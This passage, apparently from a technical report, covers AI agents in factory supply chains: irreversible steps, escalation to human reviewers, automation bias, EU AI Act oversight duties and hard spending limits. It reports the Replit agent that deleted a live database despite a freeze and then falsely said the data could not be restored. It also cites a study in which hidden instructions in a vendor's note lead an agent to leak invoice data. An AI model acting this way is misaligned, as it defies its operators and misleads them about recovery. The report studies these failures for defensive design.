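All these methods assume that the participants follow the protocol, but a supplier that answers by e-mail doesn't vote, lock its capacity or wait for a coordinator. The 48-hour confirmation period described earlier can take the place of a vote, because it keeps the old slot free. Without such a clause, the supplier can sell the slot while the company's own systems are still preparing, so the company has to treat its reply as irreversible.

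"Prepared" means less for a machine than for a database. In a database, a participant that votes yes has already saved everything it needs to complete the change. A mill can report that it has power, a sharp cutter and a free slot, but it can't guarantee that the cutter won't break halfway through, and a cut has no compensating step.

The protocols also can't correct a wrong record. Suppose the system shows 400 castings at plant B, but only 350 are on the shelf. The transfer of 300 passes the constraint check because it appears to leave exactly the 100 that plant B needs in week 1, but it actually leaves 50. All the agents have the same version of the plan, but that plan relies on the wrong count. A safety margin of 50 castings in the constraint would have stopped the transfer, and so would a count at the shelf before loading. The count has to happen before the truck leaves, because the transfer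 can't be reversed after that.

### The irreversible step goes last

If a joint decision contains one irreversible step, the company should take all the reversible steps first. Suppose plant A needs a mill slot, a truck and a customer's confirmation before it cuts the castings, and each of the three fails independently in 5% of cases. If the mill cuts first, the chance that at least one of them then fails is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%, and the company is left with parts it may not be able to use. If the cut comes last, the company only has to cancel the other steps when one of the three fails or the mill can't start.

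The order of the reversible steps matters too, though less. Let *p* be the chance that a step fails and *c* the cost of undoing it after it has succeeded. If step 1 comes directly before step 2, the company pays *c*<sub>1</sub> whenever step 1 succeeds and step 2 fails, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub>. In the opposite order, it is (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*p*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>. The company should therefore start with the step that has the lower value of

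*c*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

Steps that often fail and are cheap to undo come first. Suppose a mill slot is unavailable in 20% of cases and costs €20 to release, while a truck is unavailable in 5% of cases and costs €150 to cancel. Booking the mill first then leads to an average cancellation cost of €0.80, compared with €28.50 for booking the truck first.

The rule works only if all earlier steps stay reversible until the last one is complete. If the truck leaves at 14:00 and the agent then waits until 16:00 for the customer's answer, it may be too late to reverse the transfer. The agent should therefore order the steps by when each can no longer be undone, which may differ from the order of its tool calls.

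The company must also be able to find out whether the last step happened. If the connection to the mill breaks just after the agent sends the command, cancelling the truck could leave finished parts without transport, and sending the command again could start a second cut. After a crash, Cordon repeats an outside action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through, which is a sound rule here. Someone may have to check the mill in person to find out whether it made the cut.

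### Two irreversible steps

The rule doesn't work when two irreversible steps are useful only together, because they can't both come last. Suppose a customer orders 300 pumps in a special size. Plant A cuts the housings from castings worth €15,000, and plant C cuts the covers from blanks worth €3,000. The customer accepts only complete pumps, and nobody else can use the parts. If one plant finishes and the other then can't start, the finished parts are scrap.

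Two-phase commit doesn't solve this, because neither mill is guaranteed to still work when its turn comes. A saga doesn't either, because neither cut has a compensating step. The company can still choose the less costly order of cuts, using the formula above with the value of the material as *c*. If plant A's mill fails to start 2% of the time and plant C's 4%, cutting the housings first loses €588 on average (0.98 × 0.04 × €15,000). Cutting the covers first loses about €58 (0.96 × 0.02 × €3,000).

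That is a tenth of the loss, but in a bad case the company still scraps €3,000 of covers. To remove the risk, it has to change one of the steps so that a failure is no longer final. For example, it could keep a second mill free for the housings or get the customer to agree in advance to a later date. If it can do neither, no protocol can guarantee that both cuts happen or neither does, and the company has to decide before the first cut whether it can accept the loss.

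## When should an agent wait, and when should a person decide?

If a company can't make a step reversible, it can still choose when to take it and who decides. An agent that waits may learn that the step would be a mistake, and a person may notice something the agent has missed. But waiting can mean missing a truck or a discount, and reviewers get tired, so waiting or asking isn't always worthwhile.

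### What an open decision is worth

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to delay a decision that can't be undone. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it next year, but development is permanent. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of the option to preserve the area as a cost of developing now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait for news about prices, so the factory should earn enough to cover its own cost and the value of that chance.

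The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical stock transfer. There is a 0.7 probability that a customer of the receiving plant confirms an order, in which case the transfer gains €30,000. Otherwise it loses €40,000. The customer will answer tomorrow, but delaying the transfer by a day reduces the gain to €25,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Send now, with no way back | 0.7 × €30,000 − 0.3 × €40,000 | €9,000 |
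| Wait a day and learn the answer | 0.7 × €25,000 | €17,500 |
| Wait a day, learn nothing, then send | 0.7 × €25,000 − 0.3 × €40,000 | €5,500 |
| Send now, with a recall that limits the loss to €4,000 | 0.7 × €30,000 − 0.3 × €4,000 | €19,800 |

An agent that compared sending now with never sending would send, because sending now is worth €9,000 and never sending is worth nothing. Waiting for the answer is worth €8,500 more. This gain comes entirely from the answer, since a day's delay without it lowers the value to €5,500. But if the company can recall the castings, it should send them at once.

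In general, let *p* be the chance that the transfer is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *d* the part of the gain that a delay costs. If the news is certain to arrive, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *pd*.

With *L* at €40,000 and *d* at €5,000, the agent should send at once only if it is more than 89% sure. The recall lowers *L* to €4,000 and the threshold to 44%. Plant staff can often tell whether an agent can be 89% sure, even though they rarely know such probabilities exactly.

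The news may also not arrive. If it arrives with probability *s*, and the agent sends the castings anyway when it doesn't, waiting is worth €5,500 + €12,000*s*. That exceeds €9,000 only if *s* is above 29%. An agent should therefore wait for something specific, such as a customer's reply, a stock count or the next planning run, and set a time to stop waiting.

Waiting is harder when several agents share the same stock, because an agent that reserves castings keeps them from everyone else. Two agents can also wait for each other to decide, so that neither learns anything. A rule about which agent decides first prevents this.

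An agent can reduce the delay by asking early and doing other work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a task that ends only when the work is done and the answer has arrived. Suppose the agent has five hours of other work, and the answer has a 25% chance of arriving each hour. On average, the agent finishes in about 5.9 hours (5 + 0.75<sup>5</sup> ÷ 0.25) if it asks at the start, compared with nine if it asks at the end. In a plant, the work it does while waiting should be reversible, such as finding a truck or reserving time on a mill.

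### A rule for escalation

A person can supply the missing information, but people also make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *G* the gain from a right one. The reviewer approves a share *m* of wrong actions and rejects a share *f* of right ones. The delay costs *D* and the reviewer's time costs *c*. The expected values are

*without review: (1 − q)G − qL* and

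*with review: (1 − q)(1 − f)G − qmL − D − c.*

Review is worth more when

*q*(1 − *m*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*fG* + *D* + *c*.

The left side is the expected loss avoided. The right side is the value of good actions that the reviewer stops, plus the cost of the delay and of the reviewer's time.

For the transfer, *q* is 0.3. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of wrong transfers and rejects 5% of right ones, an hour's delay costs €500, and three minutes of the reviewer's time cost €2. Review then avoids an expected loss of €10,800 and costs €1,552, so the agent should escalate. If the company can recall the castings for a total loss of €4,000, review avoids only €1,080, and the agent should go ahead without review.

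For routine transfers, review can cost more than it saves. If only 2% are wrong, review avoids €720 in losses but costs €1,972, mostly because the reviewer rejects some good transfers. If the agent can resubmit a rejected transfer the next day, a wrong rejection costs €5,000 instead of €30,000. Review then costs €747, slightly more than the €720 it avoids.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler version, in which the reviewer makes no mistakes and waiting costs nothing. An agent should then escalate whenever its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a review costs €2 and an error €200, the threshold is 99%. The paper also proves that costs rise as the gap between an agent's confidence and its true accuracy grows. To test whether a language model uses the right threshold, it varies the model's accuracy and finds the point at which the model escalates half the time. A company could test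 its own agents this way. Having the gate estimate *q* from past results would be safer still, because an overconfident agent escalates too little.

Reviewers can't always take every case that meets the rule. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a company with time for *k* reviews should choose the *k* cases with the largest expected savings, but skip any that aren't expected to save anything. Each further review is then expected to save no more than the one before, which helps the company decide how many reviewers to hire.

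That result assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to err whether the agent's choice is right or wrong. In a plant, the reviewer and the agent may rely on the same faulty record, so both may approve the same wrong transfer. The rule also depends on a good estimate of *q*, which requires knowing what other agents are planning.

### Four forms of approval

A company can put a person's decision at different points in the work.

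| Form | What the person decides | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether a single call may run | Nothing takes effect unseen | Many requests, each with little context |
| Approval of a plan | Whether a group of actions may go ahead within stated limits | Shows how the actions fit together | The plan may be out of date when the agents carry it out |
| Approval above a threshold | Whether an unusually large or risky action may run | Leaves time for important cases | Small actions can add up |
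| Veto during the undo window | Whether to stop or reverse an action under way | No delay if nobody objects | No protection if nobody looks in time |

A person would probably notice the conflict at plant B only when approving a whole plan. If a warehouse manager approves the transfer and a buyer approves the later delivery, each sees only one of the two changes. A planner who reviews both in one weekly plan can see that they leave three weeks without castings. The approval should apply only to the version the planner saw, so that agents have to ask again if the plan changes.

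A €25,000 threshold would miss the problem, because the 300 castings are worth €15,000 and the delayed delivery €20,000. Several agents could also each stay below the threshold, so the company should count related actions as one. It should also set a lower threshold for cheap parts that can stop a line.

People write thresholds in advance and may write them badly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules written by users with step-by-step approval and with an automatic mode. In an early sample of 94 participants, the users' own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval. Only 16 of them wrote rules, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. A company could test its thresholds on past orders before relying on them.

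A veto suits actions that the company can still reverse cheaply, but it works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Sending the castings and recalling them if necessary was worth €19,800, assuming someone always notices in time. If that happens in only 80% of cases, the value falls to €17,640. Below about 79%, it is better to wait a day for the customer's answer.

Commercial agents already combine several safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires a person to watch its work on sensitive websites, and declines some tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also return control to a person, who may change the details of an action. This would be useful in purchasing, where a person may need to reduce an order for 400 castings to 250.

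### When nobody answers

Before an agent asks for approval, the company should decide what will happen if nobody responds. For an irreversible action, no response should count as a refusal. Suppose a truck carrying castings is due to leave at 14:00 and can be cancelled cheaply until 13:15.

1. At 9:00 the agent reserves the castings and sends its request to the planner on duty.
2. At 11:00 the software passes the unanswered request to a deputy.
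3. At 13:00 the request expires. The agent cancels the truck and the reservation lapses.

An approval at 13:30 comes too late because the reservation has lapsed, so the agent has to check the stock and ask again. The agent also shouldn't send the same request to one person after another until somebody agrees.

Sometimes doing nothing is more dangerous than acting. If an agent finds signs of a fault in a batch that is about to ship, and nobody answers when it asks for a decision, it should hold the batch in the warehouse rather than scrap it, because a person can release held goods later. In general, the fallback should be the most easily reversible action that prevents the harm, and the company should approve it in advance. Where people could get hurt within seconds, an automatic protection system has to act without asking anyone.

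An agent can treat a person's silence as permission when that person only has a veto and the action is easy to reverse. The log should then record that nobody objected. If it recorded an approval, a later reader might think that someone had checked the action.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose 40 agents each send six requests an hour, and a careful review takes three minutes. The resulting 240 requests would take 720 minutes to review, enough to keep 12 reviewers busy for the full hour without breaks. The assumed rate isn't excessive, since the gate that Waghmare and Sufi replayed on recorded runs would have generated about 1.6 requests per ordinary run.

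Even 12 reviewers would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and a team without spare time never catches up. With 13, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes if requests arrive at random. But a supplier's failure could set off requests from many agents at once. If the rate doubles for one hour, the agents send 480 requests and the team completes 260. Once the rate returns to normal, the backlog of 220 shrinks by 20 an hour, so it takes 11 hours to clear.

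*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also treats human review as a queue. In its model, the harm from delay can rise faster as the queue grows. In a supply chain, this could happen because more undo windows close while requests wait. If the agents escalate only a tenth of these actions, review drops to 72 minutes of work per hour, which two reviewers can handle with time to spare.

### What plant operators can handle

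Process plants have long had a similar problem with alarms. The main guidance is in two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, most recently published as *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Emerson, a control-system maker, all three set the most an operator can manage over the long term at an average of 12 new alarms an hour. EEMUA's target for steady operation is stricter, at less than one alarm every ten minutes, according to ABB, another control-system maker. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, there should be fewer than ten alarms.

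At the limit of 12 an hour, the plant would need 20 reviewers for the 240 requests. At six an hour, it would need 40, or one for every agent. These figures are only a rough guide, because an alarm usually calls for prompt action by someone who is also running the process, while an approval can often wait and may be the reviewer's only job. But the alarm limits draw on the practical experience of companies in the field, and no limit for agents' requests has that basis yet.

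Plants have often failed to meet such targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks in these industries ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, meaning more alarms than an operator can manage effectively. The figures are old, but they show how far a system meant to help operators can overload them. A company should therefore measure requests per reviewer, including peaks, from the first day.

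### What reviewers miss

People who supervise a usually reliable system may come to trust it too much. This tendency, called *automation bias*, can make their approval worthless even when they have enough time to review the decision.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each use one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless by itself because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

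| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rules and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

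Reviewers with more information approved fewer unsafe requests. Rearranging the same facts may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement.

With these error rates, the escalation rule gives a net benefit of about €3,100 for reviewing the hypothetical transfer, which has a 30% chance of being wrong, when the screen shows the short description. The net benefit rises to about €5,600 when the screen shows the combined consequence. If only 2% of transfers are wrong, review is a net loss with either screen, because reviewers reject too many good transfers.

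The volunteers were unpaid, had nothing to lose, and saw far more unsafe requests than a planner would. A planner who finds one bad request in a thousand is probably less attentive, though an experienced one also knows the parts and the suppliers. The study's error rates therefore can't be applied to a plant, but its main lesson still holds. A prompt that shows only the next action leaves out what the reviewer needs. For the transfer from plant B, a useful prompt would read "With the requested delivery change, plant B has no castings in weeks 2 to 4. Cancelling the truck is possible until 14:00 and costs €150."

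Software has to find that connection before it can display it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, a reviewer would see what looked like an ordinary request, with no warning.

Other studies have also found many bad approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who reviewed actions step by step approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Because these reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often review works.

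A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Before a company lets an agent place orders without approval, it should check how the agent's past orders turned out.

Asking people to review more actions can make a plant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as requests increase, and finds that the safest rate of escalation is below the maximum. Suppose agents propose ten harmful actions a day. One gate sends 50 requests, including eight of the harmful ones, and alert reviewers catch 90% of those, or about seven. Another gate sends 500 requests, including all ten, but tired reviewers catch only half, or five. The paper's results come from a model, not observations of people,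 so a plant would have to find its own best rate. An attacker could also deliberately flood reviewers with requests, a danger the Singapore Consensus mentions.

### Real control or a bottleneck?

Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes an AI system that works all night and leaves a long queue of recommendations for the morning, each of which needs a signature before anything happens. Employees who have approved hundreds of good recommendations may stop reading them, and their approval then delays action without providing scrutiny. The article recommends that companies sort decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty, and leave routine ones to the system.

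In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. In the expert's view, they stop worrying about the AI once somebody has reviewed its work, even though the reviewer may not understand how the AI reached its result.

The case for human approval is that people can set goals, weigh legal and ethical questions, and take responsibility. An executive at Kinaxis, which sells supply chain software, argues in TechRadar's *The AI inflection point* that people should approve high-impact decisions while agents monitor events and prepare options. The executive's example is a drug maker that runs short of a material just as a batch of medicines nears its expiry date. A wrong decision there could lead to deaths, so it is worth waiting several minutes for approval.

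Both camps want people to decide the important cases, and neither wants a person to approve every stock movement. They disagree about how much protection human approval gives. The experiments suggest that it gives some, because even reviewers with the poorest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 45% of unsafe requests. But a control that lets through a quarter to a half of bad actions is too weak to be the only safeguard when a single mistake could ruin the company.

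A company can test whether its reviewers catch harmful requests by occasionally inserting one, with the actual call disabled, and counting how often they reject it. It could also track how long requests wait and how many expire. If reviewers approve most of the test requests, the approval step mostly adds delay. The company should then send reviewers fewer requests with better information, or replace approval with an automatic limit.

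### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system or specify measures for the company that uses it. The European Commission's official online copy of the article includes the 2026 amendments.

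The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, with some exceptions. It also requires only that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness doesn't guarantee that they will resist it. The power to "reverse" an output is useless once an irreversible action has happened, so effective oversight has to begin before the action.

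### Which industrial systems it covers, and from when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties and changed their scope.

| System | How Article 14 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
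| High-risk AI in machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Agents that only plan stock, orders or production | Generally not at all | – |

The main change for factories is that the amendments removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including human oversight. The details for a robot or a milling machine therefore depend on rules that the Commission has yet to adopt.

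A *safety component* is either meant to prevent or reduce danger, or would cause danger if it failed. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a camera system that detects a person in a robot cell and stops the robot. Optimisation and automation aren't safety functions in themselves, so an agent that transfers castings between warehouses falls outside the definition. But an agent that optimises output may still count as a safety component if its failure could injure someone, for example by pushing a vessel beyond its safe pressure.

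For utilities, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to draft guidelines, draws a similar boundary. It classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it only forecasts electricity demand. A maintenance tool for gas pipelines is also not high-risk if separate safety systems keep working independently.

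Some factory agents could be high-risk because they manage workers, regardless of any machines they control. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules that apply from December 2027 also cover workforce management. An agent that assigns jobs to individual forklift drivers could therefore fall under Article 14 if it bases its choices on their behaviour or personal traits.

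Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that replaces the language model in such a system after that date should check whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.

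## Which limits hold even if every agent is wrong?

Human reviewers let some bad actions through, and a gate or a profit check fails if its rules or records are wrong. A company also needs to know how much it can lose if all these safeguards fail at once. A *hard limit* is a bound on quantity, money, rate or physical state, enforced by a system that the agents can't change. For example, the purchasing system could reject any order that takes the week's spending above €60,000.

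Such a limit doesn't depend on whether an order makes sense. It holds even if an agent misreads a quantity, an attacker plants instructions, or all agents run on the same model and make the same error. It therefore also stops a good order that is too large. To choose a limit, a company can assume that every agent makes the worst decisions the limit allows, then ask whether it could bear the loss.

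*Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems* explains why manufacturers hesitate to use agents: their combined behaviour emerges without a central controller, and nobody can simulate every situation in advance. The paper therefore proposes a region in which agents may act freely, with a separate authorisation layer to enforce the region's boundary. It demonstrates this only in a simulation of hand-tool production, and assumes that planning and scheduling stay centralised.

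### Proposing and executing

The simplest hard limit is to withhold a permission. A stock agent that can only transfer castings can't pay an invoice, even if it wrongly decides that it should. The permission should name the action and the objects, such as "transfer castings between plants A and B", because "edit stock" would also let the agent write off a warehouse's entire stock.

A company can go further and give the agent no login to the ERP system. The agent then only proposes actions, and an ordinary program, the executor, acts.

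1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields for the part, quantity, plants and date.
2. The executor compares these fields with the limits.
3. If the proposal is within the limits, the executor posts the transfer with its own login and records which agent asked for it.

The separation gives no protection if the executor runs any command that an agent types into a text field. It also fails if the agent can act without going through the executor. For example, a purchasing agent with an e-mail account can order castings by writing to the supplier, bypassing the purchasing system. A limit is also not hard if agents can edit the table that contains it or create new agents with their own budgets.

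### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit's platform offered no way to enforce it. The agent could reach the live data because development and live operation used the same database, which the team hadn't realised.

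The agent then claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered the database himself (Fortune, 2025). According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covered database changes, and SaaStr says the agent had no access to the internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Believing an agent's claim that data cannot be recovered can turn a recoverable mistake into a permanent one. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan now get seven days of history for live databases. A customer who believed the agent and did not check until day 8 would be too late to restore the data. A tested recovery procedure is therefore a better guide to whether a company can undo an action than the agent that made the mistake.

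Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced separate databases for development and live use. SaaStr reports that the agent now works only on the development copy by default, an example of the missing permissions described above. Most other details come from Lemkin. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

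### Twenty agents with €10,000 each

Individual limits don't cap the total, as the example of the five purchasing agents showed. If 20 agents may each spend €10,000 a week, together they can spend €200,000. Suppose the company can afford to lose only €60,000. It could cut each agent's limit to €3,000, but then an agent that needs €8,000 for an urgent order can't place it, even if the other 19 spend nothing. The possible total would also grow each time someone added an agent.

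A shared budget of €60,000 solves both problems, but one faulty agent could use it all up on Monday morning and leave nothing for the rest. The company should therefore also keep the individual limit of €10,000, so that it would take six faulty agents to exhaust the budget.

As with stock, the purchasing system has to check the balance and subtract the order's cost in a single step, or two agents could spend the same money. It must do this when an agent places the order, because the invoice may arrive weeks later, and by then the agents could have committed the same money several times.

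### Splitting an order

A cap on single orders is easy to evade. Suppose the cap is €10,000, and an agent tries to buy 400 castings for €20,000. The system rejects the order. Without intending to cheat, the agent may then complete its task by placing four orders for 100 castings each.

A cumulative cap adds the orders up. The table shows what happens if the company allows €12,000 a week for each supplier.

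| Order | Value | Cap of €10,000 per order | Weekly total if accepted | Cumulative cap of €12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €5,000 | Accepted | €5,000 | Accepted |
| Second | €5,000 | Accepted | €10,000 | Accepted |
| Third | €5,000 | Accepted | €15,000 | Rejected |
| Fourth | €5,000 | Accepted | €15,000 | Rejected |

The agent could still buy the rest from a second supplier or ask another agent to order it, so the company also needs a cap on the combined orders of all agents.

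If a €12,000 weekly cap resets every Monday, agents can spend €12,000 late on Sunday and another €12,000 a few minutes later. Capping the total for the last seven days, recalculated at each order, prevents this. But €12,000 a week still adds up to €624,000 a year, so a yearly cap is also needed to limit spending from an error that nobody notices for months.

### Two limits for plant B

In the castings case, the company would need limits on stock and delivery dates. Spending caps would not have helped, because the transfer costs little beyond the truck and the later delivery saves €1,000. Suppose no transfer may take plant B's stock below 200 castings, and no agent may move a delivery by more than seven days. The table shows how many castings plant B would have at the start of each week if both agents came as close to their original decisions as these limits allow.

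| Limits in force | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum stock only | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum delay only | 100 | 0 | 400 | 300 |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 400 | 300 |

With both limits, plant B never stops, although neither agent knows what the other is doing. The minimum stock lasts two weeks, and the next delivery can't be more than two weeks away. In general, separate limits protect a plant if

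*minimum stock ≥ weekly use × longest possible wait for the next delivery in weeks.*

The system has to count the seven-day limit from the original delivery date. Otherwise an agent can move the delivery by a week three times, for a total of 21 days.

Even when nothing is wrong, these limits leave plant A with 100 castings fewer than it asked for, and the company gives up the discount for the longer delay. If nobody wants to move the delivery, plant B could safely spare all 300 castings, and a check of the joint constraint would allow the transfer. The limits are cruder than this check, but they don't require a shared plan or a forecast of other agents' decisions. They still depend on a correct stock count, a supplier that delivers on time, and a plant that uses no more than 100 castings a week.

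### Rate limits and automatic stops

A rate limit gives people time to notice an error. The most an agent can commit before somebody stops it is

*orders per hour × largest order × hours until somebody acts.*

Suppose each order can be worth up to €5,000 and a buyer takes three hours to notice that something is wrong. An agent that places an order every ten seconds could commit €5.4 million in that time. With a limit of four orders an hour, it could commit at most €60,000.

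An automatic stop blocks an agent's further actions without the buyer's involvement once a measured value crosses a threshold, for instance when the agent has spent 80% of its weekly budget by Tuesday. Measurements arrive late, so the threshold has to be set below the actual limit. If the software updates spending every ten minutes and agents can commit €1,000 a minute, they may exceed the threshold by €10,000 before the stop takes effect.

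The company must also decide what happens to orders when an agent is stopped. Blocking new orders is usually safe, but cancelling every open order would involve a large number of new decisions, many of them hard to reverse. After a stop, a person should find the cause before switching the agent back on, because an automatic restart would let the same error recur.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

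On 1 August 2012, conventional software with no AI made unintended share trades for about 45 minutes at the American stockbroker Knight Capital. The main account is an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code used a switch that had once turned on the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned on the old function, which kept sending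 orders to the exchanges because the counter no longer stopped it.

The program turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but no software connected that limit to the sending of orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a stop tied to the limit would have triggered after roughly one second. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost something like $140,000. In practice the loss would have been higher, because no stop acts instantly.

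Other safeguards missed the problem for reasons that would also apply to agents:

- A price limit applied to many single orders, but not to these 212. It wouldn't have caught large numbers of orders at normal prices anyway.
- Limits for some trading groups ignored orders that were still outstanding.
- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades. It didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
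- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the program. Its technicians searched for the fault while trading continued, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Ten months earlier, a different error had cost Knight almost $7.5 million, and the company had fixed only the system involved.

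The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that would push the total past set limits, as well as orders that look wrong individually or over a short period. According to an SEC (2013) press release, Knight paid $12 million in the first case under this rule. No similar rule requires a manufacturer to cap what its purchasing software can order, but a manufacturer could adopt the same kinds of limits.

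Neither Knight nor Replit involved cooperating agents in a factory, so these cases can't show how often such agents cause losses. Knight's case shows that many small, normal-looking actions can ruin a company when its total limit is written down but not enforced. A mill is too slow to repeat an error 4 million times in 45 minutes. Purchasing software is much faster, and a supplier's automated system may confirm orders just as quickly.

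### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

Physical processes had hard limits long before agents existed. An *interlock* prevents an action unless a condition holds. For example, a milling machine's spindle won't start while the guard door is open, whatever command the machine receives.

In chemical plants, refineries and similar works, a *safety instrumented system* does this for more complex dangers. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and a device such as a valve. For example, it closes the feed to a vessel if the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61511 covers how companies specify, build, test and maintain these systems, and grades each safety function by how rarely it fails. At level 2 of 4, a function that acts only occasionally may fail once in every 100 to 1,000 times it is needed.

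The standard also requires enough separation from ordinary control that a fault there can't disable the safety function. Suppose ordinary control lets the pressure rise too far once in ten years, and the safety system fails in one of 200 such cases. If the two are independent, an accident happens about once in 2,000 years:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year.

Now suppose both use the same pressure sensor, and a faulty reading from it causes a fifth of the control failures. In those cases the safety system is blind too. The accident rate is then

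0.02 + 0.08 × 0.005 = 0.0204 a year,

or about once in 49 years. Sharing one sensor makes the plant about 40 times more dangerous.

Agents shouldn't treat a safety system as part of normal operation. If an agent trying to raise output pushes the vessel to its limit once a year instead of once every ten years, the rate with independent systems rises, by the same arithmetic, to once in 200 years. Agents should therefore work within a narrower range than the safety system allows, and must have no way to change its settings or switch it off.

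An interlock protects people and equipment, but it doesn't prevent production mistakes. An interlock that stops a mill when its door is open will still let the mill cut 300 housings to the wrong drawing.

### When a simple controller takes over

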